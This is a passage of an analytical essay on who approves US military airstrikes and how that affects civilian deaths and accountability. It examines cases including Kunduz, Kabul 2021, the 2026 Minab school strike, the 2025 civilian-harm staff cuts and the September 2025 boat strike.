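On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. Afghan forces had wanted to attack a different building, an intelligence service compound that the Taliban had seized. The American special forces commander on the ground approved the attack, although he could not see either building.

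The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and some of its communications equipment had failed. The crew then moved away from a suspected missile threat, and from their new position the compound's coordinates led them to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and chose the hospital. The officer treated the strike as protection for forces on the ground, and apparently nobody made the formal casualty estimate that a planned strike would have required.

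US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016 and disciplined 16 people. Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but called this a series of mistakes rather than a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF rejected that reasoning and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. MSF's own review found that nobody had been fighting from the hospital.

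In this case a higher headquarters did have better information. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces days earlier, and the headquarters at Bagram airfield had access to a no-strike list that included them. About a minute before firing, the crew transmitted the target's coordinates, but nobody at Bagram noticed that they matched. Someone there could have stopped the attack by comparing the two sets of coordinates, without any better judgment about proportionality than the officer on the ground.

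American forces also used the self-defence route for their last drone strike before the withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, they were expecting another attack and followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, then hit it with a missile in the courtyard of a family home. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

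The commander of the strike cell, the team controlling the drone, had the authority to approve the attack. His staff thought that the car was carrying explosives and that no civilians would be harmed. New York Times reporters later found that Ahmadi had spent the day on ordinary work errands and that the suspicious containers had probably held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The footage showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, but Said, who had the advantage of knowing what to look for, thought the child was easy to miss.

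A more senior officer who had heard the same warnings of a second bombing would probably have interpreted the video the same way. Someone outside the strike cell may have known more, as CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, but only seconds before the missile hit. As a different kind of check, Said recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the others' interpretation.

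### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, Iranians separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016, when they put up a fence, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also decorated the walls in blue and pink and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The United States still classified the building as part of the base.

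Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Minab school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

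Central Command officers had worked out the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary military findings reported by The New York Times (2026). Officials told the Los Angeles Times that an analyst elsewhere in the government had recorded alterations to the site as early as 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. It is unclear whether the analyst's note called the building a school or only recorded the alterations.

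A more general warning did reach senior commanders. Three sources told CNN that messages had warned them the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The alerts were part of the software used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said the commanders had gone ahead for "expediency". The accounts are anonymous, but they fit what other officials told the Los Angeles Times about the pressure to finalise targets quickly. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

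The press accounts give no casualty estimate for the strike. A formal estimate would probably have been far too low, because analysts who believed the building was a naval facility had no reason to expect children inside. A specialist in civilian harm might have questioned that belief, but none reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times reports that such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Hegseth's cuts had since reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and commanders had decided to leave the team out of planning.

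Senior commanders had approved the Minab target, so the mistake did not come from leaving the decision to a junior officer. Hegseth or the president might not have known any more about the building than those commanders did. But either could have allowed more time for checking or accepted a shorter list of targets on the first day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The satellite images count against this description because they show a separate, fenced school. Even if the base next door was active, that would not by itself make the school a lawful target.

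Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Current and former officials disagree about whether overreliance on artificial intelligence contributed.

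The Pentagon has not published its own findings. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted an initial report in April. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reported that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed an article in The Atlantic.

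### Evidence from larger samples

Five notorious strikes cannot show how common each kind of error is. Azmat Khan's New York Times investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) draws on 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Military investigators had visited the strike site in only one of these cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two.

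The military blamed misidentification for about 4 per cent of the cases it accepted as credible. At the sites the newspaper visited, Khan found misidentification in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The gap is unsurprising, because an officer reviewing the original video can easily repeat the original mistake, whereas a neighbour can say who lived in the house. But the visited sites were not a random sample, and the newspaper had obtained fewer than half of the Pentagon's assessments, so the percentages may not hold for the whole air war.

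Some decisions that endanger civilians come before anyone proposes an individual strike. McNerney and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa in *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022). They cited estimates of 744 to 1,600 civilian deaths, while the coalition had accepted responsibility for fewer than 200. The range is so wide partly because they had to rely on other organisations' counts.

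RAND's researchers linked the harm partly to the decision to encircle Raqqa, which trapped civilians with the fighters, and to heavy reliance on aircraft and artillery, with few American troops on the ground. An approver reviewing a strike on one house could reject it but could not give civilians a way out of the city. Referring individual strikes to a more senior approver would have helped only if that approver was also prepared to reconsider the battle plan.

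All of these inquiries share a selection problem, because investigators examine strikes that went wrong and rarely those that a review prevented. Dutch aircraft used weapons more than 2,100 times in the campaign against Islamic State, according to the Dutch government, and the commission studied Hawija because it had been a disaster. Its findings do not show how often a red card holder refused a dangerous strike, or how often planners changed one because they expected a refusal. An inquiry can therefore find that review failed in one case even if review stops most bad strikes.

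Missing cases can also make approval look better than it is. If nobody reports the deaths, or an officer dismisses the report after watching the same video, the strike is recorded as a success. To measure what approval prevents, researchers would need the original proposals, as with legal advice, and reliable information about what happened on the ground.

### Which errors a second signature could catch

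The five strikes involved different failures, and another approver would have been more useful for some than for others.

| Failure | Strikes | What another approver could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | Kunduz, Kabul | Checked the coordinates in Kunduz; probably little in Kabul without new information |
| Outdated information | Minab | Held back the target until someone checked recent images |
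| Unseen civilians | al-Jadida, Kabul | Asked for more surveillance or a smaller weapon, if there was time |
| Secondary explosions | Hawija, probably al-Jadida | Questioned the estimate for the known factory, but not for explosives nobody knew about |
| Use of the self-defence route | Kunduz, Kabul | Asked whether the threat was real and too urgent for the usual checks |

Kunduz and Minab offered the best chances to catch the error, because the government already held information that should have stopped or at least delayed each strike. A second reviewer did not have to be senior. A sergeant with the no-strike list could have caught the error in Kunduz, and a junior analyst with a recent satellite image could have caught the one in Minab. Either would also have needed the power to stop the attack or a commander willing to listen. The intelligence officer who doubted the target before the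 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had no such power and no commander willing to listen.

Senior approval also becomes less useful when there are too many targets. If one commander had spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken almost seven days without sleep. A fixed rule might deal better with outdated information, for example by removing any target from the list until someone has checked it against recent images. Applying that rule takes staff and time but very little moral judgment. Commanders could still override it, as they reportedly overrode the warnings before Minab, unless the rule also denied them that power.

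More time would probably have helped most in Kabul and al-Jadida, but waiting could also have been dangerous in both places. If the Toyota had been carrying a bomb, another hour of watching could have let it reach the crowds at the airport. In Kunduz there was much less reason to hurry, since nobody was firing from the hospital.

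## What happened when approval was moved up or down

American forces have tightened or loosened control over strikes several times since 2009, so in principle researchers could test whether civilians suffered less harm when more senior people decided. A fair test would compare civilian harm per strike before and after each change, with the same kinds of target and terrain and the same pace of operations.

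Raw casualty counts cannot show whether moving approval up or down changed the risk to civilians. Suppose a strike in open country kills 0.05 civilians on average and a strike in a city kills one. In its first year, a force carries out 80 strikes in open country and 20 in cities, and kills 24 civilians. A general delegates approval just as the war moves into the cities. In the second year, the force carries out 100 strikes in open country and 300 in cities, and kills 305 civilians. Deaths per strike have more than tripled, although the average for each setting has not changed.

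The pace of operations is harder to deal with, because delegation can cause more strikes. Lamothe notes in *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* that airstrikes rose significantly in several countries after Donald Trump loosened restrictions in his first term. If delegation doubles the number of strikes, twice as many civilians could die even if the number of civilian deaths per strike stays the same. A researcher therefore needs the total number of deaths as well as the rate, and a way to tell which of the extra strikes would have happened anyway.

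### The Afghanistan directives of 2009 and 2010

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, directed leaders at all levels to limit air and artillery strikes on houses. The published version of his directive allowed them only under narrow conditions, which NATO kept secret. Troops could still call for fire in self-defence if they had no other option. General David Petraeus replaced the directive in August 2010. Under his version, the commander approving a strike had to determine that no civilians were present, with exceptions to protect troops.

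The public texts changed the conditions for a strike much more than the rank of the person approving it, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of moving approval up. Petraeus did address authority in one clause, which barred subordinate commanders from adding their own restrictions without his permission.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from airstrikes fell faster, from 552 to 359 and then to 171. Over the same period the number of American troops roughly tripled and the fighting spread, which would normally have pushed these figures up, so the fall is fairly good evidence that the restrictions worked. But the extra troops may also have reduced the need for airstrikes, and the annual figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of the restrictions.

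In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, Felter and Shapiro (2017) defend the approach on military grounds, arguing that an army fighting a weaker enemy among the population needs to avoid alienating that population to win. NATO commanders called this "courageous restraint". In 2010, Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed Afghan civilians led to about six more violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks. This is evidence that civilian deaths hurt the military effort, but it does not show that a more senior approver would prevent them.

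### Mosul and Raqqa after December 2016

In December 2016, an order let Lieutenant General Townsend delegate approval of certain strikes against Islamic State, a clearer case of moving authority down. A coalition spokesman told the Associated Press in early 2017 that some troops could call in airstrikes without going through a strike cell. The order came a month before Trump took office, so it was not part of his administration's loosening.

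Iraqi forces began their assault on west Mosul in February 2017. The Associated Press later estimated that 9,000 to 11,000 civilians died in the whole battle for the city, at least 3,200 of them from Iraqi or coalition airstrikes, artillery and mortars. These figures include deaths before the order and deaths from Iraqi weapons, over which Townsend's officers had no authority. The main assault on Raqqa began in June, and estimates of civilian deaths there also vary widely.

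Comparing east and west Mosul is a poor way to measure the order's effect, even though most of the fighting in the east took place before the order could have had much effect and the fighting in the west came afterwards. West Mosul includes the Old City, where streets are narrow and houses stand close together. Islamic State had also trapped many residents there, and Iraqi units had already taken heavy losses in the east. Deaths per strike would probably have risen even if Townsend had kept every approval decision himself.

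In March 2017 he said the best way to end the suffering was to win in both cities "and do it fast". Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) interprets remarks like this as part of a shift from protecting individual civilians to saving more people through a quick victory, though it concedes that the evidence is anecdotal. A general who believed a quick victory would save more people might have approved the same dangerous strikes as the officers below him. Delegation and the higher death toll would then both have resulted from the decision to move faster.

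### The loosening of 2025

In February 2025, at a meeting in Germany with leaders of US Africa Command, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to approve airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. Anonymous officials described the directive in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, and Hegseth confirmed the story with "Correct". According to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), senior officers no longer needed White House approval if the government had already designated the target as terrorist. Regional commands, including Africa Command, could usually already approve defensive strikes when American or partner forces were in imminent danger.

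The directive also widened the range of people whom commanders could attack. That change could raise civilian deaths even if Washington had kept every approval decision, so the effects of the 2025 policy cannot be attributed to delegating approval alone.

From March to May 2025, American forces bombed the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and had attacked ships in the Red Sea. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, summarised in NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025*, attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to American operations worldwide that year. The figures for 2024 were two deaths and two injuries.

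All the deaths in the 2025 count came from three strikes in Yemen in April. Outlook India's *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* reports 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa, 68 in another attack and five at a home in the capital, Sanaa. The Pentagon decided not to make condolence payments for any of the three strikes.

The count leaves out 15 other incidents in Yemen that Central Command was still assessing in February 2026. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, recorded at least 238 civilian deaths in the campaign. The count also excludes everyone killed in the Pentagon's attacks on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, because Southern Command concluded that none of its 2025 operations was likely to have harmed civilians. Those attacks killed more than 200 people between September 2025 and August 2026. The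 administration calls the targets "narco-terrorists", while Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International consider the attacks unlawful killings. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials who called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke".

Lower approval may not explain the rise from two deaths to 153. American forces had also bombed the Houthis in 2024, but the 2025 campaign was heavier. Two strikes caused 148 of the 153 deaths, and all the others caused five. Ras Isa was a working fuel port with many civilians nearby. The approver there may also have been as senior as under the old rules, because CBS News could not establish whether the February directive applied to Central Command, which ran the campaign. Officials had, however, discussed the Houthis as possible targets at the meeting in Germany.

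Somalia would be a better place to look for an effect, because it falls under Africa Command, which certainly received the directive. The Pentagon attributed all the casualties it recorded in 2025 to Yemen, so its count for Somalia was zero. That may mean that approving strikes at a lower level did no harm there, or that the military confirmed fewer deaths because it investigated fewer reports. By then, the Pentagon had cut many of the people who helped investigate them.

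The 2026 war with Iran is even less comparable, because American forces attacked so many targets so quickly. According to The Intercept (2026), Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate harm per strike.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon created its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme (CHMR) in 2022, when Lloyd Austin, by then defence secretary, ordered an action plan after years of criticism over civilian deaths. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. Commands hired specialists to study where civilians lived and what they depended on, and some of them acted as a "red team", challenging the assumptions behind proposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which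 Congress required the Pentagon to run, trained officers and collected lessons from earlier incidents.

Soon after taking office, Hegseth asked the heads of the combatant commands whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. ProPublica (2026), which reviewed a memo on their replies, reports that nine chose the 65 per cent cut. The other two, who ran the nuclear and cyber commands, rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command wanted to keep its staff of 16 and warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership wanted to abolish the programme as redundant.

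Hegseth cut much more than the nine commanders had accepted. By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command had one person left doing this work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, citing The Intercept, puts Central Command's earlier staff at 10, not 16, and says the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Service members using AI systems took over some of the work of assessing where civilians were.

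The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. Some of the problems began under Joe Biden, when hiring was slow and the steering committee took until December 2024 to establish which offices were responsible for each action. Even so, at least six objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, when officials proposed to shrink or close the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision on those proposals by April 2026, but the committee had stopped meeting and the Army had stopped paying for a civilian harm database due to open in October 2025.

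The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might be failing to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy replied that the centre still had full-time staff, and refused to draw up a compliance plan. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Democrat Adam Smith told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll at a House hearing that the department was breaking the law. Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation.

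The centre's former head of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. Just Security describes concerns about the office's political independence but says many of the report's findings match earlier research by the campaign group CIVIC. The inspectors assessed the programme's progress and finished their fieldwork in September 2025, so they did not test whether the cuts contributed to deaths in Iran.

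The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restoring it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Seventy is about 35 per cent of the original number, so his proposal amounts to the mildest cut that Hegseth had offered the commanders a year earlier. In August ProPublica still said the revival could happen soon. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that in September the United States sent no delegation when a group on protecting civilians that it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters.

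### Separating lower approval from lost staff

Both changes began in February 2025, and one command had given up most of its civilian-harm work by March, the month the Yemen campaign started. Anything that went wrong afterwards could be due to either change or to neither.

Delegating approval and losing civilian-harm staff should cause different kinds of mistake. In the post office example, delegation might let a colonel decide instead of a general. The colonel might accept more risk to the residents for the same military gain, or might feel more pressure from nearby units that wanted the strike. Losing the civilian-harm staff could mean that neither officer, regardless of rank, learned that 50 displaced people had moved into the apartment block the week before.

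By this test, moving approval to lower ranks is a poor explanation for Minab, where senior commanders accepted a target based on old data. The loss of staff explains it more plausibly, because a specialist might have noticed the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Many of these officials presumably know the work well, but some helped build the programme and may favour it, and their claim can't be tested.

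A government could also have made either change without the other. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeter who worked at the centre, told Lamothe in 2025 that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints" and that approval by senior commanders could let troops respond faster. He accepted that Washington should decide on strikes with major geopolitical implications. He later became a prominent critic of the cuts. His two positions are consistent, because a commander who decides quickly has less time to ask about civilians and so needs someone who already knows about them.

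### The case for lower approval and the case against

The main argument for delegation is speed. A defence official told Air Force Times that the Biden administration's involvement in approving strikes had slowed responses to time-sensitive targets. Bradley Bowman, a former army officer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made the same case to Lamothe, though he also warned that battlefield errors can have major strategic consequences. Neither account gives the number of targets lost to delay. The complaint is credible because a target can drive away while officials confer, as Mullah Omar did in 2001. However, some of the people who escape will have been misidentified as targets.

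A commander nearer the fighting may also know more about local habits and what a strike would gain. But a general in Florida knows little more about a Yemeni port than an official in Washington does, so delegating approval from Washington to Florida saves time without adding much local knowledge.

Protecting friendly troops is the most serious reason for approving strikes at a lower level. At Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan in September 2009, American advisers under ambush asked repeatedly for artillery and air support, and officers at a headquarters elsewhere failed to provide it in time. Five Americans and several Afghans died as a result of the battle. Military investigators blamed poor leadership at the headquarters. McChrystal's directive still permitted fire in self-defence, but officers afraid of breaking a rule may apply it more strictly than intended, which would explain why Petraeus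 forbade extra restrictions. War on the Rocks reports that critics make a similar argument about large wars, saying that restraints beyond the legal minimum will cause hesitation and lead to soldiers' deaths.

A local commander, however, may see a strike's immediate gains and miss the harm it does to the wider war. Human Rights First's *The Strategic Benefits of Minimizing Civilian Harm in Counterterrorism Strikes* quotes McChrystal's warning against "winning tactical victories—but suffering strategic defeats". The 2010 research on Afghan districts supports this concern. Even a senior Pentagon official who saw benefits in the 2025 change told CBS News that it raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

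Requiring approval from a higher level can also slow a war, which may spare some civilians from bombs but leave others to die because Islamic State holds their city longer. Townsend based his case for speed on the second effect, but nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how many people a slower campaign would have killed in Mosul or Raqqa.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The Afghan figures give moderate support to the claim that stricter conditions on airstrikes saved civilians. They give much weaker support to the claim that requiring more senior approval did, because the directives mainly changed what an approver had to establish. For 2016 and 2025, the evidence is too weak to estimate even roughly what share of the deaths delegation caused. This does not show that delegation is safe, because a 20% increase in deaths per strike would matter a great deal but could easily go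 unnoticed in a battle like the one for west Mosul.

A better study would need data on refused proposals, independent counts of the dead, and the approver's rank, casualty estimate and reason for urgency for each strike. Researchers could then compare strikes with estimates just above and just below the threshold for higher-level approval. Those strikes should otherwise be fairly similar, unless staff adjusted estimates to stay below the threshold.

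The Pentagon has most of these records but has shown little interest in measuring results. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to evaluate the effect of its civilian-harm plan. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation, as the DoD Office of Inspector General noted two years later. The Army stopped funding the database that would have recorded incidents of civilian harm in a standard form across all commands.

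## How responsibility is divided among many approvers

Even if requiring a senior approver saves no lives, an armed force may want one so that somebody is responsible for each strike. But many people contribute to a strike. Suppose the attack on the post office kills thirty residents of the apartment block. The analyst could truthfully say that the brigade was in the post office, the weaponeer that the casualty estimate followed the approved method, the lawyer that she only gave advice, and the general that he relied on all three.

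### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to establish who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) complained that other writers on political ethics tended to imagine a lone leader agonising over a dilemma, although real officials seldom gather the facts and carry out the decision by themselves.

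Thompson argued that officials are personally responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group, including those who were careful.

How responsibility is divided depends largely on which excuses are accepted. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses the excuse that someone else would have done the same. This is often true in an organisation, where one colonel can replace another, but accepting it would also excuse every possible replacement and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A general who did not foresee that a particular analyst would misread a particular video can still be responsible if the general should have known that hurried staff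 were likely to make such mistakes. "I had no choice" usually means that every choice was bad. A commander with troops under fire may have had to bomb a house, but might still have been able to use a smaller bomb.

Thompson accepts that this method has limits, because investigators can identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the faults together seem small beside the harm. He therefore proposes giving specific people the job of watching for defects in the organisation and correcting them or recommending changes. If they fail, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also concedes the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

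In *The Quest for Responsibility*, Mark Bovens compares four ways of holding an organisation to account: through the organisation itself, its leaders, all its members collectively, or each individual. He finds holding each individual to account the most promising, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. The intelligence officer who correctly doubted the target before the Chinese embassy bombing had no authority to stop the attack, so he can fairly be held responsible for how hard he pressed his doubts, but not for the bombing itself.

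Neta Crawford, an American political scientist, gives more weight to the organisation's responsibility. In *Accountability for Killing* (2013) she distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic collateral damage", civilian deaths that an armed force's rules, weapons and procedures make predictable. The estimation method's omission of secondary explosions is a plausible example. An analyst who followed the method before the Hawija strike did nothing wrong by its standards, but the people who maintained it knew what it left out. Crawford holds the military as an institution morally responsible for such deaths because it can foresee them and change its practices. Thompson doubts that it matters much whether an organisation is a moral agent, since a government can fine or condemn it either way and individuals will still have to carry out the reforms. In practice the two positions are fairly close,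 because both lead to scrutiny of whoever could have changed the method.

### Five certificates and two reviewers

Splitting up the work can produce a high error rate even if everyone is good at their job. Say the attack on the post office depends on five facts, each certified by a different person: that the brigade is using the building, that the postal workers have left, that the coordinates are right, that the apartment block will stay standing, and that the street is empty. Each person is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

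In about 23% of such strikes, at least one certified fact is false, although not every false fact will get someone killed. Each certifier is wrong only one time in twenty, which may be the best anyone could do. Whoever decided that five separate certificates were enough, without asking how often all five would be correct, is more responsible for the combined error rate than the certifiers are.

Adding a second reviewer should reduce the number of bad strikes that go ahead, as long as the two reviewers don't miss the same ones. If each catches 70% of bad strikes and they work independently, both will miss only 9% (30% of 30%). If they rely on the same wrong file, they may miss exactly the same strikes. In that case 30% would still go ahead, even with ten reviewers using that file.

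Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there are 100 bad strikes, and errors in the file make 20 of them impossible for any reviewer to catch. If each of two reviewers also independently misses 10 of the other 80, both will miss the first 20 and, on average, just over one more, so about 21 bad strikes go ahead. One reviewer alone would have missed 30, so the second helps, but much less than the 9% figure suggests.

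Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. If two reviewers each catch only 45% of errors, together they miss about 30%, as many as one careful reviewer working alone. These numbers are invented, and the actual catch rates are unknown.

### What a named approver answers for

Naming one approver makes clear who made the final decision, so that person cannot later claim to have been only one voice at a meeting. The approver may still not be at fault, because under Thompson's test a general who had good reason to trust a file that turned out to be false may have a valid excuse.

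The military divided the blame differently after Kunduz and Kabul. It gave 16 people administrative penalties over the Kunduz hospital strike, including removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. This resembles Thompson's approach because several people answered for their own contributions, but it also shows the limit he described. Médecins Sans Frontières said the penalties were out of proportion to the harm.

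After the Kabul drone strike, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said publicly that he was fully responsible. Three months later, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted recommendations from McKenzie and another general that nobody be punished. The Pentagon described what happened as a breakdown in process, not negligence or misconduct.

The two outcomes broadly match the inquiries' findings, because the Kunduz investigators reported breaches of the law and the inspector general who reviewed Kabul did not. It would be wrong to punish someone just because a reasonable mistake killed children, and fear of punishment might lead officers to hide their errors. But confirmation bias, which the inspector general blamed, is a well-known danger in this kind of work. By Thompson's standard, whoever organised the strike cell without anyone to challenge its interpretation may have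 been at fault, even if the people watching the screen were not. McKenzie accepted responsibility in his statement but did not identify that person, and he received no formal penalty.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility applies only when superiors fail to deal with crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires effective control over the subordinates and also covers military commanders who should have known of the crimes. The United States is party to neither treaty, but its military recognises a similar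 doctrine.

Both articles apply only if a subordinate has committed a wrong, and an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime. If the inspector general was right that the Kabul strike broke no law, no commander could be liable for it under this doctrine. The doctrine mainly concerns superiors who let others commit crimes. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for giving the order, so prosecutors would not need the doctrine.

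### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The Trump administration's first attack on an alleged drug boat had a named approver, who had a lawyer with him, but officials still dispute press accounts of what each person involved wanted. The basic sequence is not in dispute. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, directed an attack on a speedboat in the Caribbean with 11 men on board. It killed nine, and a second attack killed the other two as they clung to the wreckage.

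According to Avaz's *Bijela kuća potvrdila drugi napad na navodni brod s drogom*, a Bosnian news report, the White House said that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had authorised Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had directed the second one within his authority and the law. Hegseth agreed that Bradley had "complete authority" to order the second strike and said Bradley had made the right call. He also said that he had not seen any survivors and "didn't stick around" after the first strike, according to Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike*. President Donald Trump said he had little information because he relied on Hegseth.

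According to the official account, Bradley held engagement authority and used it twice. The orders that gave it to him are secret, so it is unclear what they said about survivors. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists other unknowns, such as who wrote the rules of engagement and whether anyone had classed the boats as sensitive targets.

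The main dispute is about what Hegseth told Bradley. The Washington Post, relayed in Avaz's *Američki ministar odbrane izdao naredbu*, quoted two people with direct knowledge of the operation who said Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody. Two sources said Bradley had ordered the second strike to comply with that order. The Pentagon's spokesman called the whole account false. After Bradley briefed Congress on 4 December, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic congressman Jim Himes both said Bradley had denied receiving a "kill them all" order.

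CNN's sources, as summarised in Avaz's *Novi detalji o američkom napadu na brod na Karibima*, gave a slightly different version. They said Hegseth had ordered the military before the operation to make sure everyone aboard died. An order given that early would not necessarily be an order to kill two shipwrecked men, but a subordinate could easily take it as one. This could explain part, though not all, of the conflict between the accounts.

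Hegseth defended the second strike by citing the "fog of war", which may describe what he could see but poorly describes what Bradley knew. Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike* cites two people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon knew there were survivors. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that the men drifted for about 45 minutes and waved their arms while an aircraft filmed them. During that time Bradley asked his command's top lawyer for advice, and his spokeswoman confirmed that he consulted a lawyer before deciding. According to an anonymous member of Congress, Bradley said that the lawyer considered another strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected, but the lawyer's own words are not public.

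Officials and anonymous sources have also given several reasons for the second attack. The White House said it was carried out in self-defence to make sure the boat was destroyed. Castanet's sources said it was meant to sink the vessel. The Post's sources said Bradley had told colleagues the men were still legitimate targets because they might call other traffickers to collect them and the cargo. If the wreck was the target, someone had to consider the men's protection separately, whereas if the men were the target, someone had to decide whether they could still fight. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who are helpless and not fighting, and the Pentagon's legal manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

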